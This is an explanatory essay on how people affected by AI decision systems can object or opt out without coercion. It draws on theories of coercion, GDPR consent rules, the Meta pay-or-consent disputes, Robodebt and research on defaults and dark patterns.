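# Designing AI systems so that affected people can object without coercion

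## Who objects to AI systems, and what can they object to?

Banks, employers, schools, welfare offices and police forces use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to make decisions about people, or to help staff make them. Many of these systems are statistical models, which use patterns in records of past cases to produce a score, ranking or prediction for a new one. Other AI systems write text, recognise faces or carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. People object to a system that affects their interests when they say that one of its results, rules or uses should change or stop. An objection needs a channel, which is any way for it to reach someone who can act on it, such as an appeal form, a comment box, a union representative or a court.

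Institutions had channels for objections long before they had AI. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) gives reasons why these may be inadequate for AI decisions. The workings of many systems are secret or too complex to follow, so people have little basis for a challenge. Systems can also make decisions faster than human reviewers can re-examine them. And people tend to think technology is more objective than officials, so they may not suspect an error they could contest.

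Organisations have their own motive for offering a channel for objections. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2020), in *Fair and Responsible AI*, cite psychological research finding that people who have a legitimate way to contest a decision think the procedure fairer, which affects whether they accept the outcome and how they regard the organisation behind it. A channel could therefore leave people more content with a decision without making the decision any better.

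### Affected parties and those who answer them

An affected party is anyone whose interests an AI system affects, whether or not they use it. Users ask a chatbot questions or follow its advice. Decision subjects are people about whom others make decisions using an AI system. Many of them never see the system, so a benefit claimant may learn only the outcome. An employer may judge workers with one AI system and ask them to build or run another. People whose writing, pictures or records were used as training data (the examples from which a model learns) have an interest even if they never use the model. Bystanders may walk past an AI camera or share the road with a driverless car, and communities near data centres are affected too.

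These groups overlap. Houston's school district used a statistical measure of academic growth to evaluate its teachers and to end some of their contracts. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) describes how twelve teachers and their union challenged the measure in court. Those teachers were both workers and decision subjects.

Sometimes someone other than the person harmed makes the objection. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 real disputes, selected from 87 candidates in an incident database, earlier studies and the press. Individuals mostly complained or sued after suffering a loss. Public-interest groups took up harms too diffuse for one person to prove. Unions, professional bodies and employees sometimes acted before any harm occurred, as Google staff did in 2021 over Project Nimbus, the company's contract with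 the Israeli government. The collection shows the range of objectors well but not their proportions, because it includes only disputes that left a public trace and would miss a complaint dropped after one unanswered email.

Objectors face the developer, which builds the system, and the deployer, which uses it on people. A regulator can investigate both and order a change, but it may be unable to enforce the order. Several European data protection authorities have fined Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, which has largely avoided paying by arguing that it lies outside their jurisdiction. Pi and colleagues borrow a model of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens, in which one party must explain its conduct to another, and the other may question it, judge it and impose consequences. People who object to an AI system claim the judging role, but the organisations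 in the 43 disputes often denied responsibility, played down the harm or disputed the objectors' right to bring a challenge.

### One refusal, three objections

Suppose Dorota Lis, a self-employed upholsterer, asks a lender for £9,000 to buy a van. The lender scores applications with a model licensed from a software company. Dorota scores 588, below the lender's cut-off of 600, so the lender refuses her. She is the decision subject, the lender is the deployer and the software company is the developer.

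A loan applicant may object to her result. For example, her file may list a £1,400 debt as unpaid, although she cleared it two years ago. She would then want the lender to correct the entry and score her again. The lender can do this alone, without changing the model or the cut-off score.

She may object to the rule or design behind the result. Suppose her file is accurate, but the model marks down any applicant whose income varies from month to month. Dorota earns enough over a year, but unevenly, like most people in her trade. If she is right to object, other self-employed applicants have the same grievance. The lender could lower its cut-off, but only the developer can change how the model treats irregular income. In a more serious case of this kind, a Dutch algorithm for childcare benefits treated dual and foreign nationality as risk factors.

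Dorota may also object to any use of AI for this purpose. Even if the model predicts repayment well for everyone, including the self-employed, she thinks that a lender should not use a score to decide a person's livelihood, and that a loan officer should hear her out. Making the model more accurate would not address this objection. Pi and colleagues found the same stance in disputes over school grading, public surveillance and military contracts, where challengers thought the use was wrong however well the system performed.

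Their scheme has five targets. Two of them, outputs and design, match Dorota's first two objections, and a third, the context of application, matches her last. The other two are institutional practice, such as poor oversight or secrecy about the system, and the infrastructure behind AI, chiefly data centres. Complaints about oversight fit best with objections to rules, because they concern the rules by which an organisation runs its system. Residents who fight a data centre are objecting to a use, though there may be no decision subjects among them. These categories overlap. Critics of an Argentine system for predicting teenage pregnancy argued that it oversimplified a complex social problem, which is a complaint about design but is close to an objection to building the system at all.

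The burden of proof also depends on the target of the objection. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes justifying a model, which concerns its use on everyone, from contesting a single decision. Developers and deployers have to show that a model is reliable and its use defensible, while a person contesting her own decision has to find the error herself. In principle, Dorota's broadest objection therefore puts the lightest burden of proof on her, but she can't raise it through an appeal procedure that covers only her own case.

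Australia's "Robodebt" scheme shows that people can successfully challenge individual results while the rule that produced them stays in use. For four years the government matched welfare records against tax returns and issued debt notices automatically. It pressed recipients to prove that they owed nothing, although the government bore the burden of proving a debt. Recipients could seek review at an administrative tribunal, which overturned some debts for reasons that applied to the whole scheme, but the government kept using the scheme. It conceded that the system was unlawful and agreed to refund payments only after a class action. Lyons and colleagues note that many recipients had never contested their notices. Robodebt used simple data matching, so the opacity of machine learning cannot explain the failure.

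### Leaving and speaking up

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people can respond when a firm, an organisation or a state lets them down. Exit means leaving, as when a customer buys elsewhere or an employee resigns. Voice means speaking up, which Hirschman defined broadly as any attempt "to change, rather than to escape from, an objectionable state of affairs" (quoted in Heins 2020). The common channels for objecting to an AI system are forms of either exit or voice.

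| Channel | What it is | What Dorota might do | Exit or voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-out | A way to decline the system's use on oneself or one's data | Ask the lender to assess her without the model | Exit from the system, though not from the lender |
| Appeal | A request that someone review a particular decision and, if it is wrong, reverse it | Send proof that she repaid the debt | Voice |
| Feedback | Ratings, corrections and comments during use, on which the deployer may or may not act | Mark the lender's online explanation as unhelpful | Voice, with no promise of a reply |
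| Complaint | A report to the deployer or an outside body that something went wrong | Tell the regulator how the model treats uneven incomes | Voice |
| Collective objection | A demand that several affected parties make together | Press the lender through a traders' association | Voice |

Exit is quick, but managers who lose customers learn only that something is wrong and little about what it is. Exit also requires somewhere else to go. Dorota can try another lender, but she gains nothing if that lender licenses the same model, and a benefit claimant has no second welfare office to turn to.

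Voice carries more information but is harder to use. It takes time and can provoke reprisals, and the effort often outweighs anything one person could gain, so people join together, which requires them to find one another first. The political scientist Guillermo O'Donnell distinguished "horizontal" voice, in which people in the same position talk to each other, from "vertical" voice, in which they address those in charge. Horizontal voice usually has to come first. This is easier for teachers in one school district, who talk to each other, than for applicants rejected by the same scoring model, who are strangers and may each think the rejection was just their own bad luck.

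Leaving and speaking up also affect each other. Companies listen more to customers who could credibly leave. But if the people with the most options leave first, those who stay lose their most effective advocates, as Hirschman observed of parents who moved their children to private schools. An easy opt-out might therefore weaken the pressure to repair a system for everyone else. When leaving and speaking up are both too difficult or risky, silence isn't evidence of consent, and the question is whether people are being coerced, that is, made to act or stay silent because someone has made the alternative unacceptably bad.

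### Recourse, consultation and covert resistance

Much of the technical literature on helping people who receive an unfavourable decision is about recourse, which is advice on what a person can change about themselves to get a different decision next time. For example, the lender might tell Dorota that it would have approved her if she earned £3,000 more. Some researchers have built tools that list such changes automatically. The advice can be useful, but it assumes that the decision was right. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes people who seek recourse, who regard the decision as correct, from people who contest it, who regard it as incorrect. If Dorota's file contains the false debt, following the lender's advice would mean earning another £3,000 to make up for money she has already repaid.

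Huang and Grote add that recourse concerns a future decision and contesting a past one, and that the two require different information. For recourse, a person needs to know what she can change. Her best ground for a challenge, however, is often something she cannot easily change, such as her age or race, which should have had no bearing on the outcome. They also describe the setting of recourse as cooperative and that of contesting as adversarial, since a deployer may have reasons to hide its errors. A lender that offers only recourse in effect responds to every objection by telling the applicant to change.

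Consultation also differs, because an organisation that invites the public to a workshop, or asks users to help design a system, may do as it likes with the views it collects. Pi and colleagues reserve the word contestation for explicit demands that people direct at an identifiable organisation, so they leave out participation, co-design and user feedback. Feedback is harder to classify, because a thumbs-down may mean that an answer was too long or that it defamed someone. It works as an objection only if it contains a demand and reaches a person who can meet it.

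People who resist an AI system covertly are discontented with it but don't demand that it change. Dorota could move money between two accounts so that her income looks steadier than it is. She might get her van, but the lender would never learn that anyone disputed its rule, and it would refuse the next upholsterer too. People have good reasons to resist covertly where speaking up is futile or dangerous, so a low number of objections gives a deployer only weak evidence that people are satisfied.

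### From expert users to appeals

A system is contestable if it and its surrounding procedures let people challenge it and get a response. Early design work on contestability focused on expert users. In 2017 Tad Hirsch and colleagues described a system that evaluates how psychotherapists conduct their sessions. They wanted therapists to be able to correct its errors and record disagreement, because someone might otherwise use the scores as a crude measure of performance. They proposed testing to improve accuracy, explanations with confidence scores, training for users and continued monitoring. The therapists were both expert users and the people being assessed, which is rarely true of loan applicants and benefit claimants.

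Attention then turned to decision subjects. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gave people a right to contest certain fully automated decisions, without specifying how. In *Designing for Contestation*, Lyons and colleagues distinguished letting experts interact with a model to improve its decisions from giving decision subjects a way to appeal, which may not involve interacting with the system at all. They based their approach on Australian administrative law, including its notices, statements of reasons and levels of review. They also conceded that individual appeals may not reveal system-wide faults such as discrimination, for which audits may work better.

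The legal scholar Marco Almada argued in 2019 for "contestability by design", in which a representative group of stakeholders should help build the system so that fewer decisions need contesting later. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) connects this idea to the work of Kars Alfrink and colleagues, whose design framework treats contestable AI as open to dispute throughout its life. Huang and Grote prefer a much narrower notion, in which contestability means giving decision subjects information they can use to demand that a decision be revoked. They argue that the information that justifies using a model on a whole population may differ from what one person needs to challenge one decision. The narrow notion makes it clearer what a refusal letter should contain, but it excludes Dorota's third objection and anyone who is not a decision subject.

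In 2019, the Australian government proposed an AI ethics framework with contestability as a separate principle, and the comments it received show how organisations understood the term. Companies, universities, public bodies, community organisations and individuals sent more than 130 written submissions. Lyons and colleagues read the 116 public ones and analysed the 65 that mentioned contesting, appeal, redress or related terms. Respondents disagreed about whether contestability is an end in itself or a means to fairness and accountability, but many presented it as a protection for individuals against more powerful decision makers. Most saw it as an appeal after the fact, much like an appeal against a human official, and few considered building it into the system. The exceptions included the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that wanted due process designed in, and health bodies that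 wanted clinicians to be able to dispute a system's output on the spot.

That majority deserves some caution. The government's paper had described recourse mechanisms as "avenues for appeal", which may have steered the replies. The researchers found their material by searching for words such as "appeal", "redress" and "compensation", which suit remedies after the event better than design features. Most submissions came from academia and the private sector, and the researchers acknowledge that the people most harmed by such systems had little part in the study. Still, many respondents were organisations likely to run contestation procedures one day, so their assumptions matter even if the public does not share them.

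The draft principle promised a person "an efficient process" for challenging "the use or output of the algorithm". Some submissions asked for more, including a right to challenge an algorithm's features, training data and decision rules. The later wording, which Lyons and colleagues reproduce in their 2020 paper, extends to communities, groups and the environment, replaces "algorithm" with "AI system", and softens "must" to "should". It still allows challenges to the system's use or output and does not mention its design.

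## What makes a channel for objection coercive?

Suppose Dorota's lender adds a box to its form that lets applicants ask for a loan officer instead of the model. Anyone who ticks it waits six weeks for an answer, while everyone else waits a minute. Few people tick it. The lender could report that its customers are content with the model, and Dorota, who needs the van this month, could reply that she never had a choice. Who is right depends partly on what coercion is, which philosophers have debated for more than fifty years.

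### Threats, offers and baselines

Most people take coercion to mean threatening to do something bad to others unless they do what you want. The philosopher Scott Anderson, writing on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, agrees that most theorists share this idea but thinks it falls well short of being useful. One difficulty is that a proposal can be bad for someone only in comparison with something else.

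Robert Nozick's 1969 essay on coercion distinguishes threats from offers by comparing the proposed consequences of an action with those it would have in the normal and expected course of events, which philosophers call the baseline. Someone makes a threat by proposing consequences worse than the baseline, and an offer by proposing better ones. On Nozick's account, as E-International Relations' *Can Offers Ever Restrict Freedom?* summarises it, coercion also requires that the other person give in, so a worker who complains despite a threat of dismissal has not been coerced. That may be right about her, but her courage doesn't improve her employer's complaints procedure, so anyone judging a channel has to consider the threat itself as well as who gave in to it.

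"Expected" can refer to what people predict or to what they are entitled to. In Nozick's example, an owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip a beating if the slave does an extra task. The proposal is an offer compared with what the slave could predict, but a threat compared with what anyone owes him. Nozick used whichever baseline the recipient would prefer, which makes the proposal a threat.

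Harry Frankfurt objected that the normal course of events is too unstable to serve as a baseline. The lecture notes *Coercion* (2026) recount his example of a merchant who raises his prices, which leaves customers worse off than before but is only a poorer offer. Frankfurt proposed asking instead, roughly, how things would stand without the person making the proposal. By that measure, a lender that insists on using its model does not threaten an applicant, since without the lender there would be no loan. This test seems reasonable for one shop among many, but much less so for the only office that pays benefits.

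In *Coercion* (2014, first published in 1987), Alan Wertheimer surveyed how American courts had handled claims of coercion. On his theory, a proposal coerces people when it leaves them no reasonable alternative and the proposer had no right to make it. The baseline for judging a proposal is therefore moral, although he accepted that several baselines are useful and that the choice depends on what is at issue, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*.

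David Zimmerman argued in *Coercive Wage Offers* against using a moral baseline to identify coercion. He thought coercion is wrong because it undermines freedom, so we should be able to recognise it before settling who has a right to what. Otherwise a dispute about whether employers coerce workers becomes a dispute about whether capitalism is just. He asked instead whether the proposer is keeping people from a feasible situation that they would much prefer. By this standard, a bank that closes its branches and then offers customers an automated adviser looks worse than one that never had branches.

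These accounts have different implications for Dorota's box. If the lender previously used only the model, the box adds an option and is an offer. If loan officers used to answer within three days, applicants who want an officer's answer are now worse off. If a lender owes every applicant a prompt hearing from a person, the six-week wait is a penalty, whatever the lender did before.

### Being at someone's mercy

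In *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, Anderson observes that most work since Nozick explains coercion by how the coerced person's situation changes, and pays less attention to the coercer. Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom, set out in *Republicanism* (1997), starts from the power one party holds over another. His standard example is a slave whose master is kind and never interferes. Pettit argues that the slave is still unfree because the master could interfere whenever he liked. He calls this condition domination, and it can exist without coercion.

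The difference matters for objections because people may keep quiet even when no one has threatened them. If a manager reads the complaints about a scheduling tool and also decides whose contracts to renew, staff may say nothing, however decent the manager is. For Pettit, power over people is domination only when nothing forces its holder to respect their interests, so his theory does not condemn every employer and state merely for having power. A manager's promise not to retaliate is therefore weaker protection than a rule the manager cannot waive, such as California's ban on retaliating against people who use their privacy rights.

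### Manipulation, burden and having nowhere else to go

People who give in to coercion usually understand their situation well. A robbery victim hands over her wallet because she has weighed the alternative. Manipulation influences people by misleading them, hiding an option or playing on their feelings, as when a companion app tries to make a user feel guilty for saying goodbye. A burden is the time, money or effort that objecting takes. It need not involve a demand or any wish to silence people, and a badly designed form can discourage them as much as a deliberate obstacle.

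People can also lack alternatives without anyone having coerced them. Friedrich Hayek held that circumstances may limit what people can do, but that coercion requires a person who makes others serve his own purposes. If a village has only one bank because of its location, the location limits the villagers' choices but does not coerce them. The bank may still take advantage of their lack of choice, and a deployer that knows people cannot leave has less need to threaten them.

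Meta's channels for reporting illegal content and challenging moderation on Facebook and Instagram were burdensome and appear to have been manipulative. According to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*, users needed between 11 and 20 clicks to reach the reporting tool, had to supply a legal explanation, and saw prompts urging them to consult a lawyer first. TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content* explains that users whose posts Meta had removed could appeal but could not say why they disagreed. In 2026 the European Commission made Meta's commitments to change this legally binding, including a two-click limit and the removal of "emotionally manipulative language". The Commission's findings were preliminary, and it accepted the commitments without a final ruling that Meta had broken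 the law. Nobody had threatened the users of either channel, so a test for threats alone would have passed both.

### "Freely given" consent in European law

Lawyers face a similar problem when deciding whether someone's consent is valid. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent is one of several legal grounds for using personal data, and it is valid only if people give it freely. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national data protection authorities, set out four criteria in its *Opinion 08/2024 on Valid Consent in the Context of Consent or Pay Models* (2024), namely imbalance of power, conditionality, granularity and detriment. An organisation must satisfy each of them and be able to prove it.

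An explanatory recital to the GDPR rules out consent as a legal ground for processing personal data where there is a clear imbalance between the person and the organisation asking, particularly if that organisation is a public authority. The EDPB adds employers, and says a company's market position can have the same effect if users see no realistic alternative, for instance among job application portals. Where the imbalance is clear, consent can count only in exceptional circumstances, and the organisation must show that refusing has no "adverse consequences at all". This is close to Pettit's concern, because the organisation bears the burden of proof for having power, even if it has not misused it.

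Conditionality and granularity both deal with bundling. An organisation should not make a service depend on consent to data uses that the service does not need, and it should let people accept one purpose while refusing another. The company asking for consent has to offer the alternative itself. It cannot rely on a competitor offering a similar service without the tracking, because users' freedom would then depend on what other companies did.

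Detriment means that a person is harmed by refusing or withdrawing consent. The EDPB's examples include losing touch with friends, missing job openings on a professional network, and losing a portfolio built over years on a media-sharing site. The EDPB also notes that people can often consent with a single action, while refusing may take them through a long payment process.

Judging detriment also requires a baseline, and the EDPB uses a different one from Frankfurt's. It treats a new fee as especially worrying when users have long had the service for free, because they came to rely on it without expecting to pay. Frankfurt's merchant could have described such a fee as an ordinary price rise. The better explanation for the difference is that his customers could shop elsewhere the next day, while users who quit a social network would leave their contacts and past posts behind.

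The GDPR's consent rules stop organisations from describing a forced choice as agreement, but they do not forbid compulsion. A tax office that cannot obtain free consent will normally use data on another legal ground, such as a task the law gives it. The rules leave open how people can object to being compelled.

### Five conditions

The test below combines these accounts, and no regulator or philosopher has adopted it in this form. A channel is uncoerced if people suffer no penalty for objecting, have an acceptable alternative, face only a small burden, are not manipulated, and do not have to give up rights or data that the objection does not require. Only the first two conditions concern coercion in the strict sense. The other three are needed because a deployer that is barred from punishing objectors can still keep people from objecting by wearing them out, misleading them, or making them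 give up unrelated rights or data.

Suppose the lender gives Dorota a prompt and fair hearing from a loan officer, but notes her objection in a file that other lenders read as a sign of trouble. The channel works in every other way, but she is denied her next loan because she used it. A deployer can detect such penalties by comparing people who objected with similar people who did not. This comparison requires no theory of what anyone deserves, but a deployer could pass it by treating everyone equally badly.

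That is one reason for requiring an acceptable alternative. If the lender declines to assess anyone who refuses the model, it can say that it has punished nobody and has only withheld a service. Whether this is a threat is debatable, but the question matters less under the second condition, which depends on whether the person can reasonably live with what remains. The EDPB's idea of equivalence gives a usable standard. The alternative should have essentially the same functions, and be worse only where the refusal makes this unavoidable. An officer may need two hours for work that a model does in seconds, so a wait of several days could be unavoidable, but a wait of six weeks probably reflects how few officers the lender employs. For someone appealing against a decision already made, the alternative that matters is her position while she waits for the result.

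If the lender offered all this only to people who visit an office on a weekday with a notarised statement, Dorota would lose a day's earnings by objecting, and a parent without childcare might not manage it at all. Those who most need a loan would be the least likely to object. Some effort is still reasonable. Giving reasons and evidence takes effort but helps the reviewer, whereas Meta's appeals without a text box spared users that effort but made their appeals less useful. A good test is to compare the effort of objecting with the effort of accepting, not counting the effort of providing what the reviewer needs.

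Manipulation can stop people from using a channel even when it takes almost no effort to use. Dorota could get a loan officer with a single click, but beside the button the lender falsely claims that most people who ask for one regret it. She decides against it and never learns that she had a good case. The lender should still give accurate warnings, such as that officers refuse more applicants than the model does, if that is true. Similarly, according to Hunton's *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on the Interplay Between the DSA and the GDPR*, under the EDPB's September 2026 guidelines online platforms should present the options for their recommender systems equally and not nudge users towards the one based on profiling.

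The last condition covers demands for things other than money or time. The lender might consider Dorota's objection only if she waives her right to sue or hands over six months of phone records. If she accepts, she gives up one protection to get another. The same guidelines say that platforms should collect only necessary data from people who report illegal content, and should require them to identify themselves only when necessary. Dorota cannot challenge her own score anonymously, because the lender has to find her file, but it does not need her phone records to correct its record of a debt she has repaid.

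People will disagree about what counts as "acceptable" or "small" in borderline cases. Pettit's argument also applies to all five conditions, since objectors depend on a deployer's goodwill if it can withdraw those conditions at will.

### An applicant, a claimant and a worker

Suppose a company lets job applicants refuse an interview conducted by AI, but considers them last if they do. This penalizes refusal if the jobs can be filled before everyone is considered, even if the company says that no one has a right to an early place in the queue and that it is merely offering a faster route. For example, if 300 people apply for 12 jobs and managers fill them all by the 200th application, everyone who refused and is behind that point loses a chance that comparable applicants who accepted had. If the company instead makes no offers until it has considered everyone by the same criteria, being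 last is not a disadvantage. The company may also be collecting health data it does not need if an applicant must describe a speech impairment to get a human interviewer, since it could give one to anyone who asks.

Suppose a welfare office uses a model to reduce a claimant's benefit. She can accept the lower amount now, or contest it and receive nothing during an eight-week review. The office has not threatened her, and a person will review the case, but someone without savings might lose her home by objecting. Paying her the lower, undisputed amount during the review would remove the penalty for objecting, although it might still leave her short of rent. Paying the full amount would protect her better, but the office may then struggle to recover money from people whose challenges fail. Faster reviews would reduce both problems. Asking claimants to consent to the model would solve neither,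 because they could not freely refuse.

A warehouse worker believes that the software measuring her productivity miscounts heavy items. Her supervisor has never punished anyone for complaining, but receives the complaints and sets the next month's shifts. On Nozick's account, the supervisor has not coerced her, because the supervisor has made no proposal. On Pettit's, she is at the supervisor's mercy, and her silence makes sense even if her fear turns out to be mistaken. The employer can respond by sending complaints to someone with no say over shifts, letting a union representative make them, and publishing the outcomes of earlier complaints. Anonymity helps if she complains about how the software treats every heavy item, but it helps less if she disputes her own score for last Tuesday, because the details identify her.

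### Paying with money or with data

In November 2023 Meta gave Facebook and Instagram users in the European Union a choice between consenting to ad tracking and paying for a version without ads, which The Current reports cost up to €12.99 a month. People who wanted neither had to leave. Meta could say that it was making two offers and that no one is entitled to a free social network.

The EU's Court of Justice had given the company some support that July, when it said in Meta's case against the German competition authority that people who refuse consent must have an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". In its opinion of April 2024, the EDPB accepted that platforms have no general duty to be free. But it concluded that in most cases large platforms cannot obtain valid consent by offering only a choice between consenting and paying, mainly because someone who depends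 on the network and cannot afford the fee has no realistic way to refuse without detriment. The EDPB also wrote that personal data is not a tradeable commodity, and that data protection should not become a premium feature for the well-off. It recommended a third version, free of charge, with advertising that does not rely on profiles of people's behaviour, such as an advertisement for walking boots beside a post about hiking.

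According to Hunton's *EDPB Issues Opinion on Pay or Consent Models*, the opinion is not binding and calls for case-by-case judgment. The industry association CCIA Europe objected that the opinion would create a "two-speed data protection regime", with stricter rules for large platforms than for everyone else. That criticism is weaker if freedom to refuse depends on how hard a company is to leave, and not only on how one person chooses, because a company's size then affects how freely people can refuse.

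The European Commission reached its decision under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest platforms. SCL's *European Commission finds Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act* (2025) explains that such a platform must offer a less personalised but equivalent alternative to people who do not let it combine their data. On 23 April 2025 the Commission found that Meta's two choices did not provide one, and fined the company €200 million. Munch's *European Commission fines Apple and Meta for not complying with the DMA* (2025) reports that the decision covered March to November 2024. According to the International Center for Law & Economics' *A First Take on the European Commission's DMA Decision Against Meta*, a critical reconstruction of the reasoning, the Commission also regarded the two choices and the fee as coercive, so that users had not consented freely.

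By then Meta had already added a free option with less personalised ads, in November 2024. The European consumer organisation BEUC complained that users met this option late in the process, and that the wording suggested they could ignore the later steps (*Analysis of Meta 2026 changes to its consent for ads mechanism*, 2026). Meta then promised a new choice between fully and less personalised ads from January 2026. The European Commission acknowledged the promise in *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025) and said it would gather evidence once the new version was running. In March 2026 BEUC concluded that the new version still broke three EU laws and used non-neutral language to steer people towards full personalisation, according to Dinheiro Vivo's *Organização dos Consumidores da UE alerta que modelo da Meta viola normas*. BEUC campaigns for consumers, and the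 Commission does not appear to have ruled on the new version by autumn 2026.

Meta's 2023 model failed one of the five conditions because it offered no acceptable alternative, at least for users who could not pay or could not easily leave. Later versions include a free alternative, so the dispute is now about burden and manipulation. The Commission's decision against the first version does not settle either issue.

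### When nobody may leave the system

Channels for objection can be free of coercion even in taxation, policing and welfare, which rest on compulsion. The state can compel people to pay a tax without compelling them to stay silent about it, so letting them object freely does not make the tax voluntary. A taxpayer who disputes an automated assessment may still have to pay in the end, but she should not face extra audits because she disputed it.

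Compulsory systems arguably need uncoerced channels for objection more than others do, because people cannot leave them. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, describes public reasons, participation and review as part of what makes coercive government recognisably lawful. He argues that accuracy cannot replace these, because people also ask what right someone has to decide about them. On this view, an uncoerced way to object helps justify the compulsion.

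The second condition needs adapting here, as the state cannot offer everyone an alternative to being taxed or policed. It can offer a decision by an official in place of the model's, and keep the person's situation bearable during an appeal. Some tax authorities collect a disputed sum before they hear the appeal. This protects public revenue, but it prevents people who cannot raise the money from appealing. Letting them pay in instalments would protect much of the revenue and still allow them to appeal. Other burdens are harder to remove. A man whom police stop because of a mistaken face match loses his evening whatever he says, so he must be able to object afterwards and receive compensation where the harm warrants it.

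### What silence can show

The economist Timur Kuran coined the term preference falsification in 1987 for misrepresenting what one wants under perceived public pressure, and developed the idea in his 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*. People say things publicly that they would not say in confidence, so a policy that most of them dislike can look popular. The pressure need not be real. Workers who believe they will lose shifts for complaining will be just as quiet if they are wrong.

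The number of complaints about a system is hard to interpret when people may be afraid to complain. Suppose 500 people work under a scheduling tool and six complain. It could be that 100 dislike the tool and 6 per cent of them speak up, or that 400 dislike it and fear keeps all but 1.5 per cent of them quiet. An employer cannot tell these situations apart without knowing how safe people feel. Low uptake of a paid alternative is also hard to interpret. A Meta executive described interest in the paid, ad-free subscription as "very low", according to TecnoAndroid's *Meta introduce nuove opzioni per limitare i dati e gli annunci*. Users may not mind tracking, or they may mind it but be unwilling to pay €12.99 a month to avoid it.

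Kuran also described how hiding a preference leads people to hide what they know. A nurse who pretends to approve of a triage tool cannot easily report the patients it ranked wrongly, so the hospital loses evidence of errors as well as the nurse's opinion. And because people are more willing to speak once others have, discontent can stay hidden for years and then surface within weeks, giving little warning to a deployer that relied on the earlier silence.

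Anonymous surveys help if people believe they are anonymous. Where staff may doubt this, researchers can use a list experiment. They give half the staff four harmless statements, and the other half the same four plus "I want the company to stop using this tool". Everyone reports only how many statements they agree with, so a person given five statements reveals her view of the tool only if she agrees with all of them or none. The difference between the two groups' averages estimates the share of staff who want the tool gone, so averages of 2.1 and 2.6 would mean about half. The estimate is unreliable for small groups, so the method suits a chain of warehouses better than a team of twelve.

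## How can users decline or leave without paying for it?

A deployer can discourage people from opting out at any point between first telling them about the choice and the next time it asks them. Even if Dorota's lender cut the wait for a loan officer from six weeks to two days, few applicants might ask for one. Some would not notice the opt-out box, some would notice it only after the model had scored them, and others would tick it once without realising that they had to tick it again on the next application.

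### Notice, defaults and clicks

People can decline only what they know about, so an organization has to tell them about an AI system before using it. If the lender first mentions the model in its refusal letter, Dorota can appeal but can no longer decline to be scored. A loan officer who takes over at that stage also knows that the model scored her at 588, and may find it hard to judge her file independently.

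Chatbot users may disclose something sensitive in any message, so a privacy notice at sign-up is of little help. *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) describes a test of a privacy panel inside a simulated version of ChatGPT. The panel has a warning, a tool for anonymising the text, shortcuts to the chatbot's privacy settings and a button for sending the message anyway. The researchers hid their interest in privacy until afterwards so that participants would not be unusually cautious. But everyone used the plain chatbot in the first session and the panel in the second, so practice could explain part of any change in their behaviour.

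The default is what happens to people who do nothing. Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein (2003), in *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, asked 161 people online whether they would donate their organs. 42 per cent agreed when they had to opt in, 82 per cent when they had to opt out, and 79 per cent when they had to choose without a default. The question was hypothetical, but Jachimowicz and colleagues (2019), in *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions*, pooled 58 studies and found that defaults had an average effect of about two-thirds of a standard deviation, with wide variation. People may keep a default because changing it takes effort, because they take it as a recommendation, or because they think of it as something they already have.

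In the organ study, people who had to choose answered much like those who were donors by default. Chatbot users may not be as willing to let a developer train new models on their conversations. The simplest way to find out is to ask them without setting a default, but developers often turn training on and leave users to turn it off. *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* (2025) collects complaints about this. Some users could not find the setting. One pointed out that ChatGPT's label had changed to "improve the model for everyone" while the guides still used the old name. The new label also makes refusing sound a little selfish. These complaints don't show how common such problems are, since people with no trouble had less reason to write.

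In August 2025 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, began asking users of its consumer plans whether it could train on their chats. Existing users saw a large button for accepting the new terms. Below it was a smaller switch for allowing training, which was already on, so anyone who pressed the button without reading further agreed to the training.

Cookie banners provide some of the best-known measurements of how clicks and prominence affect consent. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, Nouwens and colleagues (2020) looked at the five most common consent tools on the 10,000 most popular websites in the UK. Only 11.8 per cent of the 680 banners they collected met minimum requirements drawn from European law. They also tested eight common designs on 40 people. Removing the opt-out button from the first page, so that refusing took more clicks than accepting, raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage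 points. Putting more detailed choices on the first page lowered consent by 8 to 20 points. Whether the banner blocked the page made no difference. The sample was small, and most people care less about cookies than about a loan, so the figures may not carry over to AI systems. They still suggest that a deployer can suppress many refusals by adding one click, and that "yes" and "no" should appear together, in the same size.

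### The alternative, the deadline and the next request

A person who declines the lender's model may have to wait somewhat longer. Refusing to let a developer train on one's chats need not make the service worse, since a chatbot can answer a question equally well whether or not the developer later learns from the conversation. Yet some users in the 2025 collection reported faults after they opted out, and felt pressured by these to share their data. They could not tell whether the faults were deliberate, but losing a function is a disadvantage of refusing either way.

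Bundling can also leave people who decline with a worse service. ChatGPT once had a single setting for chat history and training, so users who refused training also gave up their saved history. The simulated interface in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) follows a newer layout with separate switches for the chatbot's memory and for training, so users can refuse one and keep the other.

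People also need time to decide. Anthropic gave existing users about six weeks, after extending its first deadline, and then required them to choose before they could continue using Claude. Six weeks is enough time to read about the change or ask someone. A job applicant whose link to an AI interview expires in an hour can't consult a union or a disability adviser, even if the page presents the options fairly.

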